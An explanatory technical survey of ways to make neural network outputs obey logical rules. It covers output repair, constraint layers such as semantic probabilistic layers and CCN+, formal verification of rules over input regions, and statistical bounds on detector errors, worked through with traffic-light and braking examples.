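The simplest way to guarantee that the output obeys the rules is to correct it after prediction. For example, a rule might forbid labelling a traffic light both red and green. If the network scores a light 0.8 for "red" and 0.6 for "green", a threshold of 0.5 gives it both labels. A repair program can then remove "red", "green" or both.

*ROAD-R* compares three ways to choose which labels to change. The first changes as few labels as possible, which leaves a tie here between removing "red" and removing "green". The second gives each change a penalty equal to the label's average precision, so it favors changing unreliable labels. The third multiplies this penalty by the network's confidence in the label. If "red" and "green" are equally reliable, the third method removes "green", which has the lower score. If their average precisions are 0.4 and 0.7, the penalty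 is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 for removing "red" and 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 for removing "green", so it removes "red".

If the light is really green and the program removes "green" from a prediction of two colours, the repaired output obeys the rule but is worse than the original, because only the wrong colour is left.

On the driving videos, changing the fewest labels lowered the mean average precision of all six models, by 0.16 to 0.40 points. The method that uses both reliability and confidence never lowered it and raised it by at most 0.18. Finding an optimal repair is NP-complete, so it could take very long for some sets of rules, but a solver took at most about a millisecond with 41 labels and 243 rules.

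For some problems, a program can replace a forbidden output with the right answer. *Position* (2026) proposes checking each output of a neural sudoku solver and using a conventional solver when the output fails the check. The check takes less than a microsecond, compared with about 10 milliseconds for the network. In its example, the network solves 89.5 per cent of unfamiliar puzzles, so the conventional solver handles the other 10.5 per cent. The conventional solver can find the right answer because the clues and rules of a proper sudoku allow only one solution. The rule about traffic lights allows several outputs, so no solver can work out the light's colour from it.

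### Layers that exclude forbidden outputs

A constraint layer builds the rules into the network's last step, so it can also take part in training. Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, calculate the probability of each output as follows:

P(output, given the image) = network's probability × c / Z

Here c is 1 if the output obeys the rules and 0 if it doesn't, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. If the two colour scores are independent, the traffic light example becomes:

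| Output | Network alone | With the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Red and green | 0.48 | 0 |
| Red only | 0.32 | 0.62 |
| Green only | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Neither | 0.08 | 0.15 |

The rule is now certain to hold, but by the layer's own probabilities, its best answer has a 38 per cent chance of being wrong.

The actual layer can also learn how labels depend on one another. Ahmed and colleagues tested it on finding paths through a small grid, completing people's rankings of sushi, and finding the cheapest path across maps from a computer game. Each cell gives the percentage of outputs that obeyed the rules and then the percentage that were exactly right:

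| Task | Ordinary network | With semantic loss | With the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid paths | 7.0 / 5.6 | 75.2 / 28.5 | 100 / 37.6 |
| Sushi rankings | 2.7 / 1.0 | 69.8 / 15.0 | 100 / 20.8 |
| Game maps | 56.9 / 55.0 | 61.2 / 59.4 | 100 / 78.2 |

The layer gave the most correct answers on every task, yet 79 per cent of its sushi rankings were valid but wrong. Its errors on the game maps were milder, because the paths it chose were close to optimal. The layer relies on compiled circuits, so it becomes impractical when the circuit for the rules is too large.

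CCN+ avoids this computation by correcting the labels one at a time. Buleshnyi and colleagues explain that it puts the labels in a fixed order and rewrites each rule so that its conclusion is about whichever of its labels comes last. An arbitrary choice of order can determine which label remains. If "red" comes before "green", the rule becomes "if red, then not green", and the layer lowers the score for "green". In the opposite order, it lowers the score for "red", even though the network scored "red" higher.

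Before making corrections, CCN+ works out what the rules jointly imply. For example, "anything red is a traffic light" and "nothing moving is a traffic light" together mean that nothing is both red and moving. Without this third rule, the layer could accept "red" and "moving" and then have no permitted value for "traffic light".

*PiShield* (Stoian, Tatomir and colleagues, 2024) describes a software package that adds such layers to existing networks. A developer writes the rules in a text file, one per line, and can use the layer in training or only for prediction. When the layer was used in training, the average score rose from 0.225 to 0.241 for predicting gene functions and from 0.288 to 0.303 for labelling driving videos.

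Such a guarantee covers only what the rules literally state, as their example file for traffic lights shows. Its four rules require every traffic light to have a colour and forbid any two colours together, but they apply only if the network predicts "traffic light". An output with "red" and "green" but no "traffic light" therefore satisfies all four. The file is also too strict for Britain, where lights show red and amber together just before they turn green, so a layer that enforces these rules can never output the correct labels for that signal.

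Hard rules also have to be consistent. *DisjunctiveNet* (2026) describes a layer for rules that mix logic and numbers, and guarantees that the output will satisfy all the rules for a given input whenever such an output exists. If none exists, no layer can satisfy them all, and the normalizing constant Z in the formula for semantic probabilistic layers would be zero.

### Proving a rule for every input in a region

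Formal verification proves that a property holds for every input in a region, such as all images that differ from a given photograph by at most ε in each pixel value. Testing can only sample these inputs. A verification program instead calculates a range for each neuron that contains every value it could take on these inputs, using the ranges in one layer to calculate those in the next.

Manginas, Manginas and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification*, carry the ranges through the rules as well. In their example, a car must brake if there is a red light or a car in front, and it must either brake or accelerate. One network scores the two hazards and another divides its probability between the two actions. The probability that the rules hold is:

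P = brake + accelerate × (1 − red light) × (1 − car in front)

Suppose the program finds these ranges for all images in the region:

| | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Accelerate | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Red light | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Car in front | 0.1 | 0.2 |

P is then at least 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 0.65. The same method gives an upper bound of 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 1.15, which is impossible for a probability. These bounds are loose because they ignore that "brake" and "accelerate" must add up to 1. Adding this constraint narrows the range to between 0.79 and 0.96.

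Loose bounds can fail to certify a true property, though they never certify a false one. For example, if "brake" could fall to 0.4 and "accelerate" could rise to 0.6, the simple lower bound on P would be 0.45, but its true minimum would be 0.69.

Finding the exact bounds is much harder. The extreme values occur when every score is at one end of its range, so a direct search must try 2^n combinations for n scores. That is 16 combinations for four scores and about 2.2 trillion for the 41 labels in the driving dataset. Manginas and colleagues prove that the problem is NP^#P-hard for rules that have not been compiled into a circuit, which means roughly that each step of a hard search requires solving a hard counting problem. Compiling the rules once removes the counting, but the search remains NP-hard for every image.

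Their method therefore accepts loose bounds. It joins the networks and the compiled rules into a single computation that existing verification programs can read. They tested it on sums of handwritten digits, with a network that recognised 98 per cent of digits and pixel changes of up to 0.001. The percentages of sums that they proved robust, meaning that no permitted change to the images could alter the correct answer, were:

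| Digits in the sum | Loose bounds | Exact bounds for the rules |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90.6 | 90.6 |
| 3 | 86.1 | 86.2 |
| 4 | 81.2 | 81.3 |
| 5 | 76.7 | 78.3 |

The loose bounds had little downside here and saved a great deal of time. With changes of up to 0.01, the exact method did not finish a single five-digit sum in 72 hours, even though it could use up to 1,024 processor threads, while the loose method used only one. Marabou, a program that gives exact answers about neural networks, took an average of 314 seconds per image to verify the digit network alone.

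The researchers then tested the braking rules on frames from the ROAD-R videos. Each image had 230,400 input values, and the two networks had six layers each. The method took about 0.09 seconds per image:

| Largest change to a pixel value | Images proved robust |
|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 96.8% |
| 0.00005 | 92.7% |
| 0.0001 | 82.6% |
| 0.0005 | 6.2% |
| 0.001 | 0% |

The speed is impressive for networks of this size, but the regions are tiny. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, the smallest change that an ordinary 8-bit image can record is about 0.004, four times the largest change in the table. The method proved nothing at that largest change because its bounds were too loose to decide, so the result isn't evidence that the networks broke the rules. Manginas and colleagues suggest training networks in ways that make them easier to verify. Experiments by Flinkow and colleagues support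 this, since their training method made a rule provable for many images where the fuzzy logics had failed.

"Robust" is also a weak guarantee for the braking rules, because it means only that P stays above 0.5. Suppose "red light" scores 0.6, "car in front" 0, "brake" 0.4 and "accelerate" 0.6. P is then 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.64, which passes. But the more probable values are a red light and an accelerating car, which break the rule. Requiring P to stay above 0.75 would exclude every such case.

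The same approach could cover a soft rule, because the rule's weight is fixed after training. If a program proves a lower bound on the network's probability for "tiger" across a region where the rule's conditions certainly hold, the weight raises that bound in the same way it raises the probability for a single image.

A certified bound can also apply to just one input. *DPNL* (2026) describes a method that stops calculating an answer's probability early and tracks the probability of the cases it hasn't examined. This gives guaranteed limits on the full calculation's result, much like the circuit bounds used in training, but these limits don't apply to slightly different images.

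### Using a network to state the property

Some rules are hard to express as a region around a photograph. "The car must slow down at a stop sign" applies to every image of a stop sign, and nobody can define those images pixel by pixel. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, use a second network to detect the sign, so the property becomes "if the detector outputs 'yes', the driving network outputs 'decelerate'". Their program translates both networks into formulas and uses a solver to search for an image that breaks the property. If the solver shows that none exists, the property is proved for every possible input.

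They tested the method on handwritten digits and German traffic signs, using networks with one to three hidden layers of 5 to 35 neurons. The traffic sign images measured just 16 by 16 pixels. The 2,200 tasks covered three properties:

| Property | Digits | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
| If the detector reports a class, the main network does too | Counterexamples, one timeout | Proved in all 50 tasks |
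| The main network is confident about realistic images | Counterexamples | Counterexamples |
| Two networks give nearly the same outputs | Counterexamples | Counterexamples |

The solver therefore finished all but one task within the 30-minute limit, but only about 2 per cent of the results were proofs. Xie and colleagues had not trained the networks to satisfy the properties, so the counterexamples are unsurprising. They attribute the 50 proofs to the low resolution of the images. Another possible explanation is that the properties held vacuously, since a detector that never outputs "yes" makes the first property true. A developer can check for this by using the same solver to search for an image that the detector accepts.

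An autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input, restricted the second property to realistic images. An image it reproduces badly is probably unlike the training data. Without this restriction, the counterexamples often looked like random noise, which gives a developer little to fix.

Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (*Vehicle*, 2024) address a different problem, which they call the embedding gap. People state rules in units such as metres, but a network works with rescaled numbers that have no units. Their language, Vehicle, lets a developer write a property once in ordinary units and translates it for training, for a network verifier and for a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

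Their example is a car that a crosswind pushes sideways on a road 6 metres wide. The network receives the current and previous sensor readings of the car's distance from the centre, x and y, and outputs a change in sideways velocity. The proof has three parts:

1. If |output + 2x − y| is less than 1.25 whenever both readings are within 3.25 metres of the centre, the car never leaves the road. The proof assistant checks this without examining the network.
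2. Vehicle translates the condition into the network's units, in which readings from −3.25 to 3.25 metres become inputs from 0.094 to 0.906.
3. Marabou proves that the trained network satisfies the translated condition.

The combined proof covers journeys of any length, which no number of test drives could do. It assumes that the wind never shifts by more than 1 unit per time step and that the sensor's error never exceeds 0.25 metres.

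Daggitt and colleagues call this a toy scenario and describe Vehicle's limits. It can verify only linear conditions, and it can't verify statements that mix "for every" with "there exists". It treats the network's numbers as exact, but real networks round them, which can invalidate a proof. The proof assistant also has to rely on Vehicle's report that the network passed, although it rejects the report if someone later changes the network's file.

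### Testing what the proofs assume

*The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) warns that guarantees about neural networks often depend on simplified assumptions or resource-intensive procedures. Every proof about logic rules assumes at least that the rules are right and that the detectors respond to what their names describe.

The braking rules can be wrong in ordinary traffic, since a red light in view may apply to another lane. Manginas and colleagues kept only frames that obeyed the rules, so their experiment contains no such exceptions. Checking the rules against labelled cases before training can reveal this kind of mistake, which a proof can't do.

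Mistakes in the detectors are harder to find. If the stop sign detector and the driving network both miss signs covered in snow, the property remains true even though the car doesn't slow down. Xie and colleagues therefore advise training the detector on different data, and preferably with a different design, so that the two networks are less likely to share errors. A detector can also have learned a reasoning shortcut. Daggitt and colleagues say their approach isn't easy to apply to computer vision, because nobody has precisely defined a correct answer there. *Making Embodied AI Reliable* (2026) describes the lack of meaningful links between perception and symbols as a fundamental limit on verification.

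A developer can still bound the risk statistically. Suppose a proof shows that the car brakes whenever the detector reports a red light. The car can then fail to brake at a real red light only if the detector misses it. If the detector misses none of 300 independent, labelled photographs of red lights, the developer can put an upper bound of about 1 per cent on its true miss rate, as with rule violations. The same bound applies to the rate at which the car fails to brake at red lights.

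Testing the car's braking directly on those 300 photographs would give the same limit. The proof helps when the developer changes the driving network, because a new proof can replace a new round of testing as long as the detector stays the same. The photographs also have to represent the conditions the car will drive in. Showing that the miss rate is below one in a million would take about three million independent red lights without a miss.

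*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, a 2026 research agenda, cites work on conformal bounds for perception errors. A basic conformal method measures a detector's errors on labelled examples and uses them to set a limit for new errors. With 99 examples, a new error has at least a 95 per cent chance of being no larger than the 95th smallest measured error, provided that the new case comes from the same conditions.

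Such a limit is weaker than the crosswind proof's assumption that the sensor error never exceeds 0.25 metres. If each reading stays within the limit 95 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, ten readings in a row all stay within it only about 60 per cent of the time.
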